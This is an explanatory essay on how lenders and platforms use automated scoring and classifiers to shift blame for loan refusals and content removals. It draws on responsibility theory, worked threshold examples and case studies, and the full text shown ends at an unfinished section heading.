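# Responsibility laundering in automated loan refusals and content flags

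## How an automated refusal or flag is made, and what it means to answer for one

Responsibility laundering is the use of a system or process to hide one's responsibility for an outcome. A bank turns down a loan and tells the applicant that the decision came from the computer. A social media company suspends an account and tells its owner that an automated system found a violation. People built those systems, and other people decided how each output would affect a customer, but the customer hears only about the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call the practice "agency laundering". They compare it with money laundering, where a criminal mixes illicit cash into the revenue of a legitimate business so that it all looks clean.

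Automated lending and automated content moderation work in much the same way. Software scores each application or post, and a rule triggers an action at a certain score, called the threshold. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, here the lender or platform, and a vendor is a company that supplies the deployer with a model, a score or software. Some platforms build their own classifiers, so they have no vendor to blame. To judge whether a deployer is using its software to avoid responsibility, we need to know what decisions there were to make.

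### From a credit file to a refusal

Suppose someone in the United States applies for a car loan. The lender orders a credit report from one or more of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The report lists the applicant's accounts, balances and payment history, along with recent applications for credit and any bankruptcies or debts in collection. Other lenders supply much of this information.

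The lender will probably also use a score from a vendor, most often FICO. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, the score generally ranges from 300 to 850 and predicts how likely a person is to repay. Payment history makes up about 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. FICO leaves out income, job and address. It can score a person only if they have an account at least six months old and a lender has reported on one of their accounts in the past six months. FICO chose these criteria for creditworthiness, and they may hurt a person with a good salary and no borrowing record. FICO also does not check the credit file for errors. If a store has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the error affects the score, and the bureau and the store have the duty to correct it.

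Most lenders also look at other information, such as income, and some feed it all into their own model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls the first step in building a model problem formulation, in which people gather a dataset and turn a general aim into something a program can learn to predict. A lender's aim might be lower losses or more customers. To turn that into a prediction, somebody has to decide that "default" means, say, ninety days late within two years of signing, and label the old loans accordingly. Developers then train many versions of the model and keep the one that does best on a measure they have picked.

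Past loans are a skewed sample of applicants. Lenders often train their models on accepted applicants alone, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes, because the people they refused have no repayment record. But the model scores everyone who applies, including the sort of person the lender has never lent to.

A predicted default risk of 9% is an estimate, and it leads to a refusal only if the lender has set its limit below 9%. Bankers call this limit a "score cutoff". The American bank Huntington tells customers in *About FICO® Scores* that cutoffs vary by lender. FICO gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest interest rates to people above 730 and another that requires 760. An applicant with 745 would get the lowest rates from the first lender but not the second. A cutoff may depend on how much risk the lender will accept, the design of the product,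 market conditions or the demands of a banking supervisor.

The choice of cutoff can change the outcome for hundreds of applicants. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. It refuses 3,000 with a cutoff at 8% predicted default, and 2,200 with a cutoff at 10%. The 800 people in between have an average predicted risk of 9%. If the model is right about them on average, about 72 would have defaulted and 728 would have repaid. The software makes the same predictions at either cutoff. Someone at the lender chose 8%, and that choice turned away about 728 more people who would have repaid.

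A lender can have a good reason for its choice of cutoff. In lending, a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) points out, and in that paper's model the best threshold depends on the cost the decision-maker attaches to each kind of error. Suppose a repaid loan earns *E* and a default loses *L*. A loan to someone with default probability *p* is worth making when (1 − *p*)*E* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *E*/(*E* + *L*). A cutoff of 8% therefore suits a lender that loses 11.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and a cutoff of 10% suits one that loses nine times as much. A lender that uses 8% should be able to show that its own ratio is near 11.5, or give some other reason for the cutoff.

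Even then, someone chose which losses to count. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts the profit a lender gives up on each good borrower it refuses, then adjusts for what the lender can expect to earn by lending the same money to someone else. This is a sensible account of the lender's finances, but it leaves out the refused person's losses, such as a car not bought or a more expensive loan elsewhere. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) compared thresholds in a lending model and found the best balance of profit and fairness at around 0.98, which means lending only to the most creditworthy applicants. The paper concedes that this sharply reduces access to credit. Whether that threshold is optimal depends on how much access to credit matters, a value judgment that can't be derived from a model.

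The last step is for the lender to notify the applicant. A US lender that refuses someone must send an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement of the right to obtain them. If the refusal was based even partly on a credit report, the section of the U.S. Code headed *Requirements on users of consumer reports* also requires the lender to state that the bureau "did not make the decision to take the adverse action". Congress thus attributed the decision to the lender, even when the lender collected none of the data and did not calculate the score.

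### From a score to a removed post

A platform's classifier is a program that estimates how likely each post is to break a particular rule. Here too the work starts with people. Policy staff write the rule, and reviewers label old posts as breaking it or not. Where the rule is vague, for example about whether a post is a threat or a joke between friends, the program learns the reviewers' habits. Developers choose how to measure success. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is useless because if one post in a thousand breaks the rule, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

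The platform then picks a threshold and decides what happens to a post that scores above it, such as removal, narrower distribution, or being queued for human review.

In a second invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. At a loose threshold, the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. At a stricter threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

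| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 950 | 700 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 300 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 58% |

The loose threshold wrongly flags half a percent of the 999,000 innocent posts, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. Moving from strict to loose catches 250 more violations but adds roughly 4,500 wrongful flags, or 18 for each extra violation caught. A platform might well accept that ratio for recruitment by a terrorist group, but it would be hard to defend for mild insults. The classifier provides no basis for deciding whether catching more violations matters more than avoiding wrongful flags. The choice of threshold also affects staffing costs. If people check every flag at a minute apiece, the loose threshold creates 99 hours of work per million posts and the strict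 one creates 20.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, leaving aside its work against large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that it would keep its proactive enforcement on illegal and high-severity material but, for lesser violations, wait more often for somebody to report a post. Managers set out to reduce mistakes, and by the end of March their effort had halved them in the United States. These are Meta's own estimates, and they cover wrongful removals, not the violations it let through.

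Meta calls the share of correct actions "precision". Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff estimate it by re-reading a sample of the posts Meta acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Meta also counts the total number of mistakes because, as its *False Positive Volume* notes, the number of posts wrongly acted on rises with the volume of enforcement even when precision stays the same.

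A platform that keeps a copy of a removed post can have someone read it again, but a lender cannot check its refusals this way because a loan it never made has no outcome. The lender's records never show the 728 people in the loan example as mistakes, and the lender could find out about them only by lending to some of them.

After a platform removes a post, the author may appeal, and in the European Union the platform must give the author a statement of reasons for the restriction. Someone also has to decide whether a person reviews the appealed post or the same classifier runs again, and whether a successful appeal corrects the training labels or only restores that post.

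Every statistical system makes errors, as engineers will point out. Cooper and colleagues trace how this fact becomes an excuse. They build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that developers could dismiss harm as the result of unavoidable "bugs". Machine learning makes the excuse stronger, because a developer who promised 94% accuracy can attribute any particular mistake to the other 6%. But in both invented examples, the deployer could have reduced one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and the people affected by the errors had no say in that trade-off.

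### The drunken captain

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people who argue about automated decisions often shift between them. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished these meanings in a 1967 essay. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and Joel Feinberg with showing how confused the earlier literature was. Hart's example was a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship, and Rubel and colleagues use it to distinguish four ideas.

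A ship's captain has role responsibility because the job includes anticipating rocks and weather and steering accordingly. A lender has the same kind of responsibility for its lending, and a platform for its moderation, no matter who wrote the software.

Causal responsibility concerns what explains the wreck, and any decent explanation would include the drinking. Things can be causally responsible as well as people, so both a storm and a classifier can be. An outcome usually has several causes. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest counting as a cause anything that is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the credit file, the model and the cutoff all helped to cause the refusal of an applicant at 9%. A lender that points to the model has therefore named only one of the causes.

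Capacity responsibility concerns whether the captain was in a condition to answer for the wreck. A captain who drank because of extreme clinical anxiety may not have been. Lack of access to the relevant facts can also remove capacity. Moral responsibility, as Rubel and colleagues define it, requires the role, the causal link and the capacity. Porter and colleagues treat liability to legal sanction as a further sense of responsibility.

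Deployers have the most to say about capacity. No manager knew that this applicant would be refused, and perhaps nobody could explain why the model gave her 9%. Some philosophers go further and argue that there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. The threshold examples count against this view in many cases. The lender could not have named the 728, but before acting on any score it could have worked out that there would be about 728 of them. Some harms are harder to foresee, such as those caused by a model that has learned an unsuspected proxy for race. The question is then whether the deployer should have looked for them.

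Rubel and colleagues adopt the view that a morally responsible party owes the other side an account of its reasons in terms they can understand. Gardner similarly treats the ability to explain oneself as the basic kind of responsibility, from which liability to blame gets much of its importance. A person can explain themselves by justifying an act or by excusing it. Someone who is shoved into a bystander can only say what caused the collision. "The model returned 9%" likewise only gives a cause of the refusal. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to explain why its limit is 8%, and neither the vendor nor the software can do that for it. Rubel and colleagues use these distinctions to build a five-condition test for laundering, which centres on a responsible party that obscures its own causal role and so fails to give a proper account.

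### Answering to somebody

An explanation helps a refused borrower little if nobody can question it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing in 2007 about public bodies in the European Union. Cooper and colleagues apply the definition to algorithmic systems, where it fits a private lender fairly well.

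Deciding who should answer is the hardest part, because outsiders can seldom tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate. For an automated refusal it is also the least practical, since the analyst who labelled the defaults may have left years ago and the score came from another company. If the deployer answers as an organisation, the applicant doesn't have to find the individuals responsible. The deployer can then look for them internally or take the matter up with its vendor.

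A deployer has to answer for all the choices involved, from how "default" is defined to how appeals are handled. Whether the software ran correctly is only a small part of this. The forum the deployer answers to might be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a journalist. Cooper and colleagues would also include the harmed person and anyone who speaks for that person.

Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad press, and the forum need not impose them itself. But Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Meta's pages on precision are useful and more candid than they had to be, but they don't give a person who has lost an account a way to question Meta.

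A settlement in Massachusetts shows most of what answering for an automated refusal involves. *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used a three-stage algorithmic process in which "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. The state alleged that the company's AI models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) says that Earnest "failed to mitigate" the risk of such harm, a charge about the company's own conduct. The allegations also covered manual underwriting, according to *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd. The settlement did not establish that the allegations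 were true, but the state, as the forum, had questioned the lender, and the lender agreed to pay $2.5 million.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes much confusion about who answers for an automated decision. A software agent is a program that pursues a given goal with little supervision. Porter and colleagues describe a recent kind, language models that can use tools or online services to carry out complex goals independently over long periods. A bank might use one to read payslips, query a credit bureau and issue the refusal. The term describes how the program operates, not its moral or legal standing.

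A legal agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal or make it liable. For example, a firm that signs contracts on a lender's behalf is the lender's agent.

A moral agent is a being that can understand reasons and be fairly blamed. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently. Other writers reach the same conclusion because AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. On this view, software can have tasks but no duties. Nissenbaum compares it to a bullet, which plays an active part in a shooting but intends nothing, and Cooper and colleagues repeat the comparison. The law, however, treats companies as persons, and most philosophers who write on the subject accept that companies can be morally responsible, though Porter and colleagues think this responsibility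 ultimately rests with the people inside them.

Customers can be misled when a deployer says "agent" in the software sense and they take it in the moral one. "Our lending agent declined your application" is accurate if a program issued the refusal, but to most people it will sound as though somebody considered the case. The legal sense doesn't excuse the lender either, since a principal can be liable for what its agent does.

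## Testing whether responsibility is being laundered

"Our lending agent declined your application" can mislead a customer without being false, so wording alone can't settle whether a lender is laundering its responsibility. The lack of an obvious culprit can't settle it either, because computers make it hard to find who is responsible even when nobody is trying to avoid blame. In 1996 Nissenbaum described four reasons for this, which she called barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues updated the list for machine learning in 2022.

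### Four ways responsibility goes missing

One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum found at several levels. Software companies spread development decisions over many people, separate teams write separate parts, the program relies on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Machine learning involves even more parties, because developers often start from a model that a large technology company has trained for general use. If a lender adapts such a model and it treats some applicants unfairly, the technology company may be to blame for not stating what the model was suitable for, or the lender for using it anyway. Cooper and colleagues think investigators can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

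Another barrier is the excuse that bugs are unavoidable. Nissenbaum counted errors of modelling and design as bugs, as well as errors of coding. But ideas about which bugs are unavoidable change over time, because once a new debugging tool can catch an error, leaving it in starts to look negligent.

The computer can also become a scapegoat. When a computer takes over a person's job, people tend to blame it for any harm, and once they have one explanation they look less hard for others. Cooper and colleagues show how a margin of error can be used as a scapegoat too. Suppose a vendor guarantees that a classifier will wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of innocent posts, and the classifier stays within that limit. The platform can then treat the 0.5% as a fixed property of the software, although people decided to accept it. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold would have cut these wrongful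 flags by about nine-tenths.

Cooper and colleagues point out that a platform may also change its excuse when a user complains. If she objects that a good average doesn't justify removing her post, the platform can call her case a bug. If she won't accept that, it can reply that the classifier is working as specified.

Even sound mathematics can be used as an excuse. When Northpointe was accused of bias in COMPAS, its program for estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, the company answered that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the program showed no bias. Such definitions can conflict, but somebody still has to choose between them and defend the choice.

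Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Technology companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim liability for it in licences and terms of service. A vendor may refuse an independent audit by claiming that its model is a trade secret. It may also accuse the user of misusing the product, which Cooper and colleagues say has happened after Tesla Autopilot accidents.

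These barriers can be weakened. For example, many computer scientists developed training methods to reduce discrimination by their models rather than dismissing it as one more bug. But a lender may face all four barriers and still be open about its part in a refusal, so an accusation of laundering needs evidence that the lender took advantage of the confusion or added to it.

### The five conditions

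Rubel and colleagues hold that an organisation launders its agency when all of the following are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity, such as deciding who gets its loans.
2. It gives something or someone else, such as a program, a committee or an employee, a part in causing what happens there.
3. It presents that other party's work as having morally important qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. It may do this openly or by implication.
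4. By bringing in the other party and vouching for it, the organisation obscures how much of the outcome it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

In their first example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies, a field named after a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects. She controls the curriculum and could cancel the courses herself, but that would enrage the colleagues who teach them. So she hands the decision to a committee and fills it with people who she knows want the field gone. When the phlogiston specialists complain, she tells them that the committee made the decision.

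The chair meets the first condition because the curriculum is her job, and the second because the committee's vote helps cause the abolition. By delegating to a committee, she implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly and might surprise her. That impression hides her part in the result, since she picked the members for their views. Her colleagues can't ask for her real reasons, because as far as they know her only decision was to set up a committee.

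Phlogiston studies may well have deserved to be cut. Rubel and colleagues think the deeper wrong is that the chair stopped people with a legitimate interest from demanding her reasons. An organisation can therefore launder its responsibility even for a good decision. A lender that correctly refuses a bad risk still owes the applicant an honest account of how it reached that decision.

In another version of the story, the chair also wants the field gone, and she knows that any full committee will vote against the field because it has so few supporters. She delegates anyway because she is committed to democratic government in the department. Here the first four conditions plausibly hold, but the fifth does not. She only has to explain why she set up the committee, and she can do so honestly. Both chairs get the same result and might say the same words to their colleagues. To tell them apart,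 an investigator would have to find out how each chose the committee's members.

### Cases that pass and fail

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let it target people in a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The system displayed a message that this audience was too small and suggested adding others, such as people interested in the "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. When the story came out, the company explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Facebook had never intended or anticipated such a use.

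Rubel and colleagues believe her but still call Facebook's explanation laundering, because it directed attention to the algorithm and away from the company's decision to build a system that sold advertising without paying people to check the categories. One could object that a company avoiding responsibility would hardly promise to fix the problem, as Facebook did. Rubel and colleagues answer that the promise shows the problem was within Facebook's control all along. They also accept that Facebook may only have been negligent, in which case it had less responsibility to launder.

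Uber is a useful comparison because it launders responsibility for one feature of its app but not for another. The app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, and it offers the next ride before the current one ends. Critics call these tricks manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues don't count them as laundering because Uber has openly described them as ways to keep drivers working. Surge pricing is different. Uber predicts when demand will outstrip supply and urges drivers to work at those times for higher fares. If enough of them respond, supply catches up and the higher fares vanish. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber defined the surge, designed the pay system and sent the messages that helped to end it, so blaming the market left out most of what drivers needed to know.

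In 2012, the Houston school district set out to improve teaching by firing its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a proprietary program from the company SAS that estimates each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results. Over the first three years, the district pushed out between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct a mistaken one because, it said, it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's report. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on their due process claim.

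Houston defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even if it was, measuring pupils' progress is different from measuring a teacher's effect on it. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores, and that rankings based on such scores are unstable. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its responsibility, because it told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective when the scores could not show that.

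Rubel and colleagues give a court as an example of a body that avoided laundering responsibility. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when giving him a sentence in the maximum range, although the program's developer, Northpointe, had made clear that it was not designed for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors, such as Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. According to Rubel and colleagues, this left responsibility with the trial judge. He would have laundered it if he had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS.

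This is the least secure of their verdicts, because it depends on believing the judge. He may have seen the score first and found his other reasons afterwards. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the judge's explanation would then be hiding the software's influence, whereas laundering normally hides the person's. Either way, the defendant gets an inaccurate account. One could check by looking at how the same judge sentences defendants whose scores and records conflict.

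### "The model declined you"

In the earlier example, a lender refuses an applicant because its model estimates her risk of default at 9% and the lender's cutoff is 8%. The lender tells her, "The model declined you."

The lender is responsible for its lending, and it gave the model a part in the refusal by choosing to use it. By relying on the model for a decision this important, the lender also vouches for it, at least by implication, and does so openly if its website calls the process "objective". These are the first three conditions, and nearly every automated lender will meet them.

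One test is whether the wording of a refusal shows the lender's part in the decision. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 9%, and somebody at the lender has decided to refuse everyone above 8%. "The model declined you" suggests that the software made the decision. The lender would make its own part clear by writing, "We refuse applications when we estimate the risk of default at more than 8%, and we estimated yours at 9%."

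Whether the lender meets the fifth condition depends on how it answers when she asks why the limit is 8%. If it can justify the limit from its own profits and losses, she has an answer she can dispute. If it only repeats the score, or says the model is too complex to explain, it has failed to account for a choice its own managers made. A single bad sentence in a letter is therefore a reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't prove laundering.

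### "Our systems detected a violation"

A platform that sends this message to a user meets the first two conditions just as easily. It writes and enforces the rules, so it can't plausibly claim that it only carries other people's posts. It also chose to let a classifier trigger the removal.

The word "detected" does more to satisfy the third condition than anything in the lender's sentence. A classifier only makes an estimate, but "detected" implies that it responded to something already there, as a smoke detector responds to smoke. At the loose threshold in the earlier example, the message would be false for five in six of the users who received it. Uber's talk of the market similarly presented the company's own policy as a fact that it had merely observed.

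The message also hides the platform's decisions about what the rule covers, where to set the threshold and whether anyone should read a post before it is removed. An adequate explanation would include which rule the post supposedly broke and why the platform tolerates so many wrongful removals to enforce it. The platform may have good reason to keep the exact threshold secret, since spammers could use it to evade the classifier. It could still tell users roughly how often it gets such removals wrong and why it thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

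### Laundering by accident

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether responsibility laundering needs intent, though they think their definition is compatible with inadvertent laundering. None of the five conditions mentions a motive. The comparison with money laundering might suggest that intent is needed, since a money launderer knows that the cash is dirty.

Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, argues that laundering often happens innocently, when an organisation tries to help people understand an opaque system by using simple, human-like comparisons. A lender might write, "Our assistant looked carefully at your finances and didn't feel comfortable offering you a loan." The writer means to be kind, but the sentence attributes the refusal to something that has no feelings and can't answer for it. In Johnston's view, this weakens the applicant's ability to seek recourse. Some people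 do take such language at face value. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 computer science students and found that 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

There is some tension between this argument and the story of the department chair. The first chair seems guilty largely because her committee was a sham, and the second seems innocent because she meant well. But the second chair would also have a problem if she let colleagues believe that she had no view on phlogiston studies and could not have kept the decision for herself. Her good intentions would make her less blameworthy, but her account would still be incomplete. It seems best to say that an organisation can launder responsibility by accident, and that it deserves more blame if it does so intentionally. Intent also becomes easier to establish with time. A lender may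 not realise at first that its friendly explanation misleads people, but if it keeps using the explanation after several complaints, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

### When perhaps nobody is to blame

Some harms look like responsibility laundering, but no one may actually be responsible for them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this in 2004, and Rubel and colleagues describe his argument in some detail. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control what it does. But a learning machine can change its own rules while running, so Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. His examples include a lift that adapts to patterns of use and strands an executive, a program that wrongly diagnoses lung cancer, and a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

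In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze connects the problem to a standard philosophical view that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. When software refuses a loan without anyone's approval, nobody directly controls the decision, and if nobody can predict how the software will decide, nobody has the required knowledge. The software isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.

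The argument is strongest when everyone has been careful. Eva Schmidt gives such a case in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*. A company automates its hiring with a system it bought because a trusted independent body had certified it as free of bias. The developers had also tested the system for discrimination and found none. The system still rejects a Black woman because of a rare bias that appears only for certain combinations of race and gender. Publishing every document wouldn't reveal a guilty party, because nobody concealed anything or skipped a reasonable test.

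Later writers found that "responsibility gap" could mean several things. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) observes that some authors ask whether anyone can deserve punishment, while others ask who is answerable, meaning obliged to explain and justify conduct. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) adds a gap in attributability, which concerns whose values a decision reflects. This gap can appear even when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer follows a program's recommendation to refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 8%. That limit implies that a default is 11.5 times as bad as a repaid loan is good, but the officer may never have considered that ratio or agreed with it. Zeiser thinks the problem is most obvious when software recommends an action, but can also arise when it only supplies information.

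One of these gaps can exist without the others. In Schmidt's example, it may be unfair to punish anyone for the discrimination, but the company can still explain why it automated its hiring, what tests it relied on and what it will do for the woman it rejected. If it refuses, it can't blame the unpredictability of its software.

The usual reply to Matthias is that choosing to deploy an unpredictable system can itself be blameworthy. A lender may not know which applicants its model will treat unfairly, but it can foresee that the model might treat some of them unfairly. If it deploys the model without adequate tests, it takes a risk with other people's interests and can't use its ignorance as a defence. Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that if the toy's manufacturer sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a child, pleading that machine learning is opaque would itself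 launder responsibility.

That reply works well against careless deployers but less well against careful ones. Schmidt accepts that deployers are often indirectly responsible, but doubts that this covers the company with the certified hiring system. Blaming someone for taking a risk is also different from blaming them for the harm that followed, and the risk may have been reasonable. In their 2021 version of the argument, Rubel and colleagues imagine an agency that replaces arbitrary human assessments of defendants with software, while admitting the software's biases. The agency may create a responsibility gap for individual errors, but it openly accepts that it must justify using the software at all. They contrast this with "preemptive laundering", in which an organisation sets up a system specifically so that nobody can hold the organisation to account.

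Goetze proposes that developers and deployers should take responsibility even when they don't deserve blame, as parents do when a child breaks something. This means explaining the decision, apologising, repairing the damage, and replacing the system if they can't explain its decisions. The comparison with parents is a little strained for a bank that bought its model from a vendor, but the bank profits from the model and can switch it off, which seems reason enough to expect the same of it.

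### When the junior employee takes the blame

Suppose a lender requires a junior analyst to approve every refusal that its model recommends. She receives 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. She can see the scores but not the reasons for them. When a newspaper discovers that the lender has been refusing creditworthy people, the lender announces that an employee failed to follow its review procedure, and it dismisses her.

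The analyst has become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here, according to EPIC's summary of Elish's work, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. An *Observer* column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane as examples.

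In the best-known recent case, which also involves Uber, one of the company's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent, as Porter and colleagues accept, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite its well-documented engineering failures, so she alone carried criminal liability. A person in a crumple zone may therefore deserve some of the blame, but it is unjust for that person to bear all of it.

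Porter and colleagues would judge how much blame an employee deserves by asking whether her task was achievable, whether she could realistically have acted differently and whether she understood the situation well enough. The junior analyst's situation falls short on all three. If the lender had given her an hour for each file, the full reasons and the authority to approve the loan, its complaint about her would be much more plausible.

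An organisation can use a crumple zone to launder its responsibility. The "something or someone else" in the five conditions may be an employee, and Rubel and colleagues note that a human in the loop can hide an organisation's part just as well as software can. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Kyle Kingsbury's prediction that companies will employ people as "meat shields", who answer for the machine learning systems they supervise. Kingsbury's examples include the people Meta hires to review automated moderation decisions. A crumple zone isn't always laundering, however, because journalists or prosecutors may blame the employee without any encouragement from the employer.

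Investigators can avoid creating a moral crumple zone, in which the person closest to a failure takes the blame for the whole system. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. *Accountability sinks*, an essay from the blog 250bpm, recounts how she told her supervisor what she thought had happened and later testified at the official hearings. Nobody punished her. The investigation found broken radar, poor visibility and distracting duties, problems that would have remained if the airport had replaced her.

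### When nobody can change the result

The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a different problem. Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) reproduces the publisher's description of his book, in which organisations delegate decisions to a rule book or standard procedures until nobody can find the source of a mistake. For example, an airline gate attendant tells a passenger that she has lost her seat, but can neither give it back nor put her in touch with anyone who can.

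Davies's main point, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, is that a sink works only if it prevents the affected person's feedback from influencing how the system operates. The same page gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find her room isn't ready, and the clerk can offer her a voucher but no room. Her complaint never reaches the executive who made the cuts.

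The 250bpm essay describes a card company whose cards had room for names of up to 24 characters. Employees noticed that some applicants had longer names. Because there were few of them, the business team decided to reject them rather than redesign the card, and the company didn't tell them why. This accountability sink didn't require AI, and nobody had to say anything false about a computer.

A lender can launder responsibility for loan refusals through ordinary procedures. Branch staff can't override the model, and call centre staff can only read out the refusal. The complaints team confirms that the software ran correctly and closes the case. Each employee follows the procedure, and the managers who set the cutoff never learn that anyone complained.

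Davies proposes a law that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. This is right about the gate attendant and the call centre worker. A careless reading, though, would let an organisation escape accountability by removing everyone's power to change its decisions. Somebody removed that power and could restore it, so the law should lead us to that person. A Working Library adds that accountability also requires a story of how the decision came about, which an organisation may owe even when it is too late to change the result.

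Fixed procedures can also be good for customers. A branch manager who can't override credit scores can't do so to favour friends, and the 250bpm essay gives pilots' checklists as an example of rules that make people safer. A procedure becomes an accountability sink when it gets a case wrong and nobody who hears about it can correct the case or the procedure.

### Telling them apart

Suppose a lender updates its model and begins to refuse people who have recently moved house, many of whom have always paid their debts. It tells them all that the model declined them. An applicant can't tell whether this is laundering, a responsibility gap, a crumple zone or a sink. An investigator with access to the lender's files could look for the following.

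| | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility laundering | Managers saw the pattern in tests, launched anyway and told staff to attribute refusals to the model | Managers explain what they knew, why they launched and who set the cutoff |
| Responsibility gap | Careful tests, some by outsiders, missed the pattern, and nobody had warned of it | The lender skipped an ordinary test or ignored a warning |
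| Moral crumple zone | The lender blames an analyst who had 72 seconds per case and no reasons to examine | The analyst had the time, information and authority to stop the refusals and ignored the problem |
| Accountability sink | Call records show staff passing complaints around, and none reach anyone who can change the model or the cutoff | A known employee can reverse refusals and sometimes does |

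More than one of these may be present. The lender could dismiss the analyst and tell the press that machine learning is unpredictable, while its complaints team keeps closing cases.

Dates are especially useful evidence. On the day of the update, the lender might not have known that the model would penalise people for moving house. After fifty complaints from people who had just moved, it should have known, so it can claim a responsibility gap only for the refusals before that point. If the complaints never reached the risk team because the lender had built an accountability sink, the lender is responsible for the team's ignorance, even though that ignorance is real.

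## Choosing whether to treat the system as a tool, a legal agent or a person

Even if an investigator discovers that a lender's managers knew their model was turning away good borrowers, a rejected borrower needs a legal claim against somebody who can pay to get compensation. Her claim depends partly on how the law treats the software. The law could treat it as a tool, as a risky agent without intentions, or as a person with duties of its own. Courts could also use agency law to hold the software's supplier liable. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so personhood would need new legislation.

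### A tool whose user answers for everything

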